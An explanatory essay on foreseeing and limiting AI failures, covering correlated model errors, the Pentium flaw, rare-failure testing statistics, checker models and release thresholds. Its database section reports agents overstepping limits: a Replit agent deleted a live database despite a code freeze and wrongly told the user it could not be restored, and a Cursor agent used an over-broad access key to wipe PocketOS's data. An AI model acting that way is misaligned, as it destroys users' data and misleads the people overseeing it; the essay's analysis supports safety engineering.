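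Buying the second model from another company may not solve this, because a backup that fails on the same questions is of little use, whatever the reason for the overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some correlation is expected, because an outcome that nobody could foresee gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that two models can agree more than chance predicts without any real dependence, if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Difficulty explains less when models also choose the same wrong answer, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*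 (2026) cites research in which models from different providers did so more often than chance would predict.

Finally, an accuracy rate averaged over ordinary users does not account for people who deliberately try to cause failures, for instance by planting false information on the web. Thomas Germain, a podcast host at the BBC, published a blog post naming himself the winner of a hot-dog-eating championship he had invented. A day later he searched for the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists, and Google's AI ranked him first. Google replied that its protections block most spam and that most such examples are searches nobody would really make. That reply is fair for this example, but someone promoting a fraudulent clinic would target a search that patients do make.

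### The Pentium division flaw

In 1994 the chip maker Intel had to deal with a very rare error in millions of identical Pentium processors. The Pentium did division by looking up successive digits of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries, and five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a technical history, traces the fault to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table. Most divisions never used the five entries, but when a Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplied the result by 3,145,727 again, it gave 4,195,579 instead of 4,195,835. Every chip with the faulty table made the same mistakes on the same numbers.

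Intel had found the flaw in its own tests by the summer of 1994, considered it trivial, and corrected the design without telling customers. In October a mathematics professor named Nicely found errors in his work on prime numbers and, when Intel's technical support did not help, wrote to computer magazines and other contacts. Sharangpani and Barton (1994) then set out Intel's case in the 31-page *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*. IBM Research (1994) published a very different estimate on 12 December, the day IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers.

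| | Intel's estimate | IBM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division is wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions by a spreadsheet user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Time between errors for that user | 27,000 years | 24 days |

The results differ by a factor of roughly 400,000. The error rate accounts for a factor of 90, and the number of divisions accounts for almost all of the rest.

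Intel calculated its error rate by assuming that people divide random numbers, which IBM disputed. A computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 stores a number very slightly below 3, and numbers just below certain whole numbers were the most likely to trigger the flaw. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, called them "bruised integers". In Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, Pratt estimated that the error rate ranged from one in 40 billion for random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable programs.

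IBM's count of divisions was less convincing. In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, published in the trade journal Microprocessor Report in December 1994, Gwennap objected that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates, and a division that was right the first time will be right again. He also noted that IBM sold a competing processor. He thought Intel's estimate was reasonable for ordinary users, but that engineers doing up to 100 million divisions a day could get an error every three months, and a few mathematicians could get one every day. The mathematician Edelman (1997) wrote that evaluating the risk to Pentium users "may very well be infeasible".

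Even on Intel's figures, the flaw was not rare across all its customers. Gwennap estimated that Intel had shipped 4 to 5 million faulty chips. If each did 1,000 divisions a day, there would be a wrong result on one of the chips about every two days. In Intel's defence, people put up with much more frequent failures. Gwennap estimated that a Pentium ran for an average of 200 years before failing physically, and a typical Windows program for a matter of days before failing. But those failures usually crashed the computer, whereas the division flaw gave a wrong number without warning.

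At first, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could persuade it that they needed the accuracy. On 20 December Intel (1994) apologized for a policy that had seemed "arrogant and uncaring" and offered a free replacement to any owner who asked, though it still described the flaw as "an extremely minor technical problem". Gwennap had expected the original programme to cost less than $10 million. Intel's 1994 annual report records a charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off the chips.

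MicroDesign Resources (1995), the publisher of Microprocessor Report, thought much of the criticism of Intel's statistics was unjustified and concluded that the issue was "image, not statistics". Customers had expected processors, unlike software or cars, to work perfectly every time. But they also had more specific complaints. Many were infuriated to learn that Intel had known about the flaw since the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Offer Replacements for Flawed Chip*. And engineers could not use an average of one error in 27,000 years to determine whether last month's calculations were right.

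Gal predicts in *Get ready for machines to make mistakes* that people will be more forgiving of AI because it does things that humans also get wrong, such as recognizing speech in a noisy room. That seems plausible for a misheard command, because the speaker notices the error at once and can repeat the command. A wrong drug dose or an invented legal case is more like the Pentium's wrong numbers, because the person relying on it may have no reason to check.

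## Can designers know the failure rate before release?

Once Intel's engineers had found the faulty entries in the Pentium's division table, they could calculate which divisions would go wrong. The designer of a learned system has no such table and must estimate the error rate by running the system and checking its outputs. The limits of this method matter for moral responsibility, which requires that a person could foresee the harm, and for negligence, which depends partly on what a careful company would have known. Testing measures common failures well, but the amount of testing needed rises steeply as failures become rarer, and statistical shortcuts only partly solve this problem.

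### What a clean test can show

Suppose a designer tests a system n times, on independent and realistic inputs, and it never fails. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails will often get through a short test. If the true rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The designer can reject any value of p for which that chance is below 5 percent, since a clean result would then be an unlikely fluke. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

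(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, a designer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the number of tests is about three times 10,000. "95 percent confidence" means that if the true failure rate were higher than one in 10,000, fewer than one in twenty series of 30,000 tests would have no failures. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95 percent chance of being that reliable.

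Designers of many products can do enough testing to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 answers. This takes 30,000 tests without a failure, or 500 hours of work if a person spends a minute checking each answer. But a claim of one failure in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure and 50,000 hours of checking, or about 25 years of one person's working time. A single failure during testing raises the number of tests needed for the 1 in 10,000 claim from 30,000 to about 47,000. Even a system that fails ten times less often than claimed has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests.

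A system that passes every test can still cause a lot of harm. If customers use it a million times a day, 30,000 tests without a failure rule out more than about 100 failures a day, but there could still be 90.

### Failures too rare to wait for

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. Civil aviation commonly requires critical equipment to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

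Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which means more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

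Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. Using Bayes' theorem, they found that the chance of a further t hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure should therefore give it an even chance of running for another 1,000, and would need to see a billion failure-free hours to give it an even chance of another billion.

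Good reasons for optimism can justify a stronger claim, but a record of successful products is a weaker reason than it seems. If a company's last n products all met the requirement, and we knew nothing about its methods beforehand, the estimated chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that chance is 86 percent, far below the certainty needed for such a requirement.

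Fixing faults during testing doesn't remove the need for long tests either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a command and control system in which engineers fixed faults as they appeared. By the 40th failure, testing had taken 22 times as long as the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th, 70 times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining faults are those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run to be confident that the repaired program is at least as good as the old one. This is especially difficult for learned systems, because retraining to correct one answer can change many others.

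A designer might hope to reach a very low failure rate by combining several programs that seldom fail, but would then have to show that they seldom fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers who tested them for 100 years would probably still see no joint failure. The engineers might then wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

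Systems that get few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time are an exception. On Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls from over a million years to about 16 months. A company can also speed up testing of a chatbot by running thousands of copies at once, but checking the answers then becomes the bottleneck. Revisiting their argument in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt was now about whether the test set-up and the program that judges the results could be trusted. They also denied having set any universal limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its designer can collect.

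A system with an unproven failure rate is not necessarily dangerous. Strigini (2025), in slides for an engineering workshop, cites scheduled air travel as remarkably safe. He also recalls that in the 1980s Littlewood asked of Airbus's one-in-a-billion figure, "how exactly did you turn that requirement into a claimed fact?" The same question applies to an AI company that advertises such a figure before release, because the figure can only be a target or the result of a calculation based on assumptions.

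### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the no-failure formula to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. By 2015 Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles.

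Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. For an estimate accurate to within 20 percent, the company would need to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the estimate in a 95 percent confidence interval. At the human death rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions, from RAND and others, rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula, and it makes little difference when 96 deaths are expected.

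Waymo alone has since reported well over 100 million driverless miles. But the target of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and deaths are too rare to compare directly over such distances. At the 2013 human rate, we would expect about one death in 100 million miles, and there could easily be none or two by chance. Injuries are common enough for a useful comparison, since human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries over the same distance. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. City streets differ from the national average, so a fair comparison needs a benchmark for the same kind of roads.

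Waymo could collect this evidence only by putting driverless cars on public roads. Before release, a designer can learn something about minor crashes, but measuring a death rate as low as a human driver's requires exposing the public to some of the risk. The software also changes over time, which makes early miles weaker evidence about the current cars.

### Making rare failures common

Instead of waiting for a rare failure, a designer can make it more frequent and then correct for having done so. This method is called importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to harmful answers from language models. They make an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, collect k answers to a question from the copy, and calculate

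estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

- xᵢ is the i-th answer from the altered copy, and Σ means adding up over all k answers.
- h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 if not.
- p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would give exactly that answer.
- q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered copy would give it.

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the copy gives it half the time. The ratio of these probabilities, p/q, is 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 answers from the copy will be harmful, so the estimated failure rate of the original is about (1/500) × 250 × (1/5,000), or 1 in 10,000. If designers instead drew 500 answers from the original model, they would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful answer.

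The estimate is right on average if the copy can produce every answer the original can. But if the copy hardly ever produces a kind of harmful answer that is more common in the original, a typical run will miss it and the estimate will be too low. Much of the work therefore goes into choosing a copy that gives the same kinds of harmful answers as the original, but more often.

Before using this method, Angell and colleagues showed why it is needed. They gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without any of the tricks people use to get around safety training. Each model answered every request once, always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling.

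| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts a request if at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so it does not mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually gives harmful answers. But a designer who tried each request only once would have found five problem requests out of 313, although the model could fail on more than 230.

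Some of the increase may be due to the judge, which was a language model. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, that alone would put 63 percent of requests in the right-hand column. Its error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower, because false alarms at a rate above about 1 in 50,000, spread evenly over the requests, would have pushed Olmo's figure above 17.9 percent. It may have made more errors on the other models' answers. To measure a very rare failure, a designer needs a judge that errs even less often than the system fails, because otherwise most of the failures counted will be the judge's mistakes.

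Importance sampling matched the results of the 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from only 500. The comparison is rough for failures that rare, since 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one on average. Angell and colleagues also used the method to measure how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter users or make things up, and again needed fewer samples.

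The method requires access to the model's internals. If a company keeps its model private, a hospital or airline that builds on it cannot make the altered copy, so the designer can learn things about rare failures that the deployer can't.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows how such estimates can go wrong. Parulekar and Liu estimated how often a random input would make a very small language model choose a particular word. The models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most likely word. An earlier experiment with more than 4 billion inputs had established the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Two methods that search for inputs that make the model choose the word often found none for the rarest words, and so estimated a probability of zero. A third method avoided zeros but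 tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words. Parulekar and Liu's own method was closer to the true probabilities on average, but its errors varied more from word to word, and some of its estimates were far too low.

The best method depends on whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. For a designer deciding whether to release a product, an estimate of zero is the most dangerous error, because it looks like proof that the failure can't happen.

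### Forecasting from a small test

Angell and colleagues' method estimates the risk of one question at a time, but after release a model will get millions of questions that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how risky the worst of those questions will be. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the models they tested.

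The method starts by measuring, for each test question, the probability that the model will give a harmful answer. This probability varies between questions even when no answer in the test was harmful. Jones and colleagues found that if P(n) is the highest probability in a typical set of n questions, then −log P(n) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest questions in the test and use it to predict P(n) for larger n.

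For example, suppose the riskiest question in a set of 100 has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in a set of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A designer who stopped at 1,000 questions would probably have seen no harmful answer.

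Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test requests instead of only the riskiest.

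However, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A designer can use such a forecast to see that a failure is likely after release, but it is too imprecise to rule one out.

As a shortcut, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for telltale words. They predicted whether the riskiest question would produce such an answer more than half the time, and were right in 75 percent of cases. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, though a model's choices in such questions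 may not match what it does in open-ended work.

In all these experiments, the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the test. A popular model gets billions of questions, so a real forecast would have to extend the pattern much further than anyone has checked.

### Unfamiliar questions and unimagined failures

Every method so far assumes that the test resembles real use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and suggest drawing test questions from past conversations or a small trial release. That helps an established company more than a new one. It also does not cover people who change their approach in response to the model, or uses that become popular only after release.

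Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst of the 25 rewrites. A designer who tested only the original wording could have estimated its failure rate precisely and still missed the much higher rate for that rewrite.

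More rewrites would help, and Angell and colleagues could predict the worst risks in one part of their collection from estimates on the rest. But a designer also has to define failure before measuring how often it happens. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is hard to read. They scored texts with a standard readability formula and used a sampling method that favours extreme scores. They could estimate the frequency of texts far too rare to appear in 4 million ordinary samples, using about as much computing as those samples would need. Some of the most extreme texts were mostly the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. The model gave them a surprisingly high probability, although nothing like them was in its training data.

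Dorman and colleagues found these texts because they chose to measure readability. If they had measured politeness, the same method could have missed them. Such a study need not be too expensive for a large company. Theirs used about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Google's Gemini models process in a few seconds, based on the volume Google reports.

### Rates, types and instances

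What a designer can foresee depends on how specific the prediction has to be. The pharmacy chain with the dosing chatbot could test it on 30,000 realistic questions before release and have a pharmacist check the answers. If eight answers give a wrong dose, the chain can foresee a *rate* of roughly 1 in 4,000. It can then use its number of customers to estimate how many people will get a wrong dose each year. Designers can foresee most everyday errors of a widely used system in this way, including made-up facts, misread images and failed software tasks, as long as someone can check the outputs and the test resembles real use.

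A company about to release a driverless car cannot measure how often it will kill someone. But its engineers know that it may hit a pedestrian at night, or a child who runs out between parked cars. They can foresee the type of failure, and perhaps an upper limit on its rate. Designers of language models are in the same position with many rare harmful answers, since forecasts of the rate can be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and rewording a prompt can change the risk by more than that. Knowing the type is often enough to choose a precaution. Engineers can decide that the car should slow down beside parked cars without knowing how often children run into the road.

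An *instance* is a single failure that affects a particular person. The pharmacy chain cannot predict that a certain customer will get a wrong dose on a certain Tuesday, and if the error comes from a random draw, more testing would not change this. But if the error is repeatable, a tester who finds it once has in effect foreseen every instance of it.

Designers can estimate an upper limit on how common a type of failure is, even if nobody has imagined it. If people read 30,000 realistic outputs with an open mind, any type of failure that occurs more than once in 10,000 uses has at least a 95 percent chance of turning up, provided that they recognise it as a failure. Turing's method for estimating how many birthdays are missing from a model's training data also works for failures. If testers find 200 failures and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind, about 15 percent of the failures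 after release will be of kinds that the testers have not seen.

A designer can credibly call a failure unforeseeable if it is very rare or arises only in circumstances that no reasonable test would have included. Some product liability laws recognise a related defence, that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The excuse is much weaker when the company did little testing. If a failure occurs once in 2,000 uses, a company that checked 500 outputs had only a 22 percent chance of seeing it, but checking 6,000 would have raised that to 95 percent.

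## What should designers do about the failures that remain?

Some failures will remain when customers start to use a system, however carefully its designer tests it. Engineers who build trains, aircraft and chemical plants have long dealt with the chance of failure that remains after all their safety measures, which is called the residual failure probability. They measure risk as the frequency of a harm multiplied by its severity, so they can reduce it by making failures rarer or less damaging. For AI systems, limiting the damage is often cheaper than making failures rarer.

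### The order of safety measures

Under safety standards for machinery, the designer first tries to remove a hazard, then guards against whatever is left, and only then informs the user about the rest. The manufacturer of a packaging machine might replace a cutting blade with a heat seal. If the machine needs the blade, the manufacturer puts it behind a cover that stops the motor when opened. A warning label comes last because it works only if people read it, remember it and act on it.

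The pharmacy chain with the dosing chatbot can remove the hazard by copying every dose from the approved label. If the chatbot writes its own answers, a separate program can compare each dose with the maximum on the label and block any that is higher. A notice telling customers to check with a pharmacist is the weakest of these measures.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems*, recommend guarding a learned system with simpler, conventionally built programs that catch its errors before they cause a failure. Makers of flight software rely mainly on avoiding faults, which requires a nearly complete understanding of how the software works, and Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can yet understand a learned system that well. If a failure happens anyway, the system should fail safely, as a train does when it breaks down and stops.

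A guard of this kind needs a precise definition of danger. It's easy to write a rule that blocks doses above a maximum, but a guard on a driverless car has to detect pedestrians, which requires a learned system that can also be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers of guards in such cases, with the simplest at the bottom. They also warn that a recovery plan is no use when the failure is irreversible.

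### An agent that can delete a database

Suppose a company lets an agent maintain its software, and each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the customer database. Rebuilding the database would cost $50,000, so the expected loss is $5 per action. The company could switch to a model that makes this error a tenth as often, or keep a backup that cuts the cost of a deletion to $500.

| Measure | Chance of deletion per action | Average loss per deletion | Expected loss per action |
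|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $5 |
| Better model | 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | 50 cents |
| Backup | 1 in 10,000 | $500 | 5 cents |
| Better model and backup | 1 in 100,000 | $500 | 0.5 cents |
| Backup that fails one time in ten | 1 in 10,000 | $5,450 | 54.5 cents |

At 200 actions a day, the agent would delete the database about seven times a year, for an expected annual loss of $365,000. The better model reduces this to $36,500. The backup reduces it to $3,650, even though the agent makes as many errors as before. But the backup itself has to be reliable. If it fails in one deletion out of ten, as in the last row, it reduces the loss slightly less than the better model does.

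An accident of this kind happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change. According to SaaStr, the business community he founded, he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did so himself.

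Lemkin's instructions made a deletion less likely but could not prevent one, because language models do not always follow instructions. He also had not realised that the preview and live versions of his software shared a database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company responded with changes that do not require the model to make fewer mistakes: it introduced an automatic separation between development and live databases, improved its tools for restoring data, and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

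In April 2026 an agent caused a similar loss at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting what it treated as test data. It deleted the live database with a single nine-second request to the hosting company, Railway. The backups, stored on the same volume, seemed to be lost too, so PocketOS began rebuilding its customers' bookings from payment records and emails.

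Railway later recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account, written by Abdelwahab. The agent had found an access key on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account, when a key for a single project would have been enough. People who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", and Railway has now extended the 48-hour delay to programs.

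The company that trained the model, the one that built the agent, the host and the customer could each have reduced the damage. Railway's change is especially useful because it works for any agent and for careless people. An agent's designer can't assume that every host will offer an undo button or that every customer will choose the narrowest access key, but can build the agent to ask for limited permissions and refuse a key that grants more than the task needs.

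These measures have drawbacks. An agent with no access to live data can't repair it, and a company that delays deletions keeps information that a customer may have wanted erased at once. Some actions, such as sending an email or giving a patient a drug, can't be undone, so the agent has to make the right decision beforehand or stop and ask.

Kalai and colleagues' rule for when a model should abstain from answering also works for actions. If deleting an unneeded database saves $5 and deleting the wrong one costs $50,000, the harm is 10,000 times the benefit, so the agent should go ahead only if its chance of being right is above 10,000/10,001, or about 99.99 percent. An agent can follow this rule only if its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

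### How reliable are agents?

Rabanser and colleagues examined this question as part of a broader study of reliability. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from safety engineering:

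- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed formats and broken tools.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks a rule, such as the rule against changing a booking without permission, and how serious the violations are.

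Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and very small ones on the assistant tasks. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

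The results on confidence matter most for deciding when an agent should abstain. In recent models, average confidence is closer to the average success rate. But on the assistant tasks, models have not become noticeably better at reporting higher confidence when they succeed than when they fail, and some of the newest have become worse. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of its tasks and reports 90 percent confidence every time has the right average confidence, but that confidence can't help it decide which tasks to stop on.

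Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into one reliability score but report safety separately. Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on each of the other dimensions and commits a violation of the highest severity in 1 percent of tasks. Its safety score is 0.99. If the researchers averaged all four, it would get 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for an agent that never broke a rule. The average would almost completely hide the difference between a harmless agent and one that does something disastrous in every hundredth task.

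Separate reporting only partly solves this problem, because 0.99 still looks like a good score. The severity scale also stops at 1, so a leaked address and a bankrupted customer could count equally. In customer service, recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and most of their violations were minor. But 26 tasks run five times each make only 130 runs. Even if a model had no violations in them, the rule of three would allow a violation rate of about 1 in 43, or higher if the repeated runs are not independent.

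Newer models may do better. GPT-6.2 Astra, released after the models in this study, was much more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on *Humanity's First Exam*, though that test does not involve actions. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements as an agent gets more autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10 percent of tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately.

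### Checks that share the agent's blind spots

A designer can also have a second model approve each risky action, but errors that the two models share will still get through. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a formula from research on conventional software. Let b be the chance that the first model makes an error in a given situation, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Both vary from one situation to another, and the share of cases in which an error gets through is

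average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss more errors in the situations where the first model tends to make them. For example, suppose one situation in ten is hard for both models. The first model makes an error in 10 percent of the hard situations and never in the others, so its average error rate is 1 percent. The checker misses 55 percent of errors in hard situations and would miss 5 percent elsewhere, for an average of 10 percent. A designer who multiplied the averages would expect an error to get through in one case out of 1,000. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.55, or about one in 182.

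A designer can detect this by planting errors in a test set and comparing how often the checker misses them with how often it misses the agent's own errors. Here it misses 10 percent of the planted errors and 55 percent of the agent's, a ratio of 5.5. If the two models' failures were independent, the ratio would be 1.

In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written independently by human programmers also failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Ghanem cites two 2026 studies that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found many shared failures. He also cites research that found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Even models from different vendors share errors, partly because vendors train on much of the same public text.

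A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment can help more. For example, a rule that rejects every deletion request for the live database won't fail because the situation is confusing. But the rule protects only against the dangers its author thought of, which is a reason to use a second model as well.

### How low is low enough?

After taking these measures, a designer has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. British safety law requires employers to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a court ruling in 1949, this has meant that a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose the database backup costs one cent per action. It saves $4.95, so the company clearly has to buy it. If a person then approved every action at a cost of $1, that would save at most another five cents, and the company could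 reasonably decline. (Courts make a related comparison in negligence cases.)

This rule sets no fixed number, and it becomes stricter as precautions get cheaper. Regulators often combine it with numerical limits, and what a limit means depends on the unit in which it is expressed.

| Target | Permitted rate | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation: a failure that could destroy the aircraft | 1 in a billion | Hours of flight, for each such type of failure |
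| Industrial control, highest level: equipment that rarely has to act | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Occasions when it has to act |
| Industrial control, highest level: equipment in continuous use | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | Hours of operation |
| British guidance: highest tolerable risk of death to a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | People exposed, per year |
| British guidance: risk of death low enough to need little further work | 1 in a million | People exposed, per year |

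Regulators based the aviation figure on past accidents. Serious accidents had occurred about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or about one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failures that could destroy it, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or about one in a billion hours.

The industrial figures come from the standard IEC 61508. Rabanser and colleagues quote the stricter end of the first range, without a unit. An emergency valve that has to close once a year and fails one time in 10,000 will fail about once in 10,000 years. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day with the same failure rate per action will fail about once every ten days. A company that advertises its agent as 99.99 percent reliable therefore can't claim to meet an industrial standard just because the numbers look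 alike.

Aviation regulators require a software development process that becomes stricter as the possible consequences of failure get worse. They don't expect anyone to prove by testing that software meets the one-in-a-billion figure. The process depends on engineers being able to trace how the software meets each requirement, which they can't do for most learned systems. An AI designer who adopts the aviation target without an equivalent process has no basis for claiming that a system meets it.

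### Three tests for release

Before releasing a system, a designer can check whether its error rate is below an absolute limit, whether it does better than the people it replaces, or whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 people for skin cancer, of whom 500 have it. Doctors would miss 40 of the cancers and send 2,000 healthy people for a biopsy. The classifier misses 25 and sends 4,000. If the limit is one missed cancer in a hundred, the classifier fails, because it misses five in a hundred. It does better than the doctors on missed cancers but worse on false alarms. Weighing the benefits against the harms means judging whether finding 15 more cancers justifies 2,000 more unnecessary biopsies.

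An advantage of an absolute limit is that a company can't justify exceeding it by pointing to benefits for other people. But the limit can also block a system that would save lives. If driverless cars killed half as many people per mile as human drivers do, they would still fail any limit close to the aviation target, and people would keep dying in ordinary cars at the higher rate.

Waymo's record is the best evidence for the comparison with people. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's published rates imply about 182 crashes that injured someone over that distance. Average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,023, so Waymo's rate was 82 percent lower. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, it was 95 percent lower.

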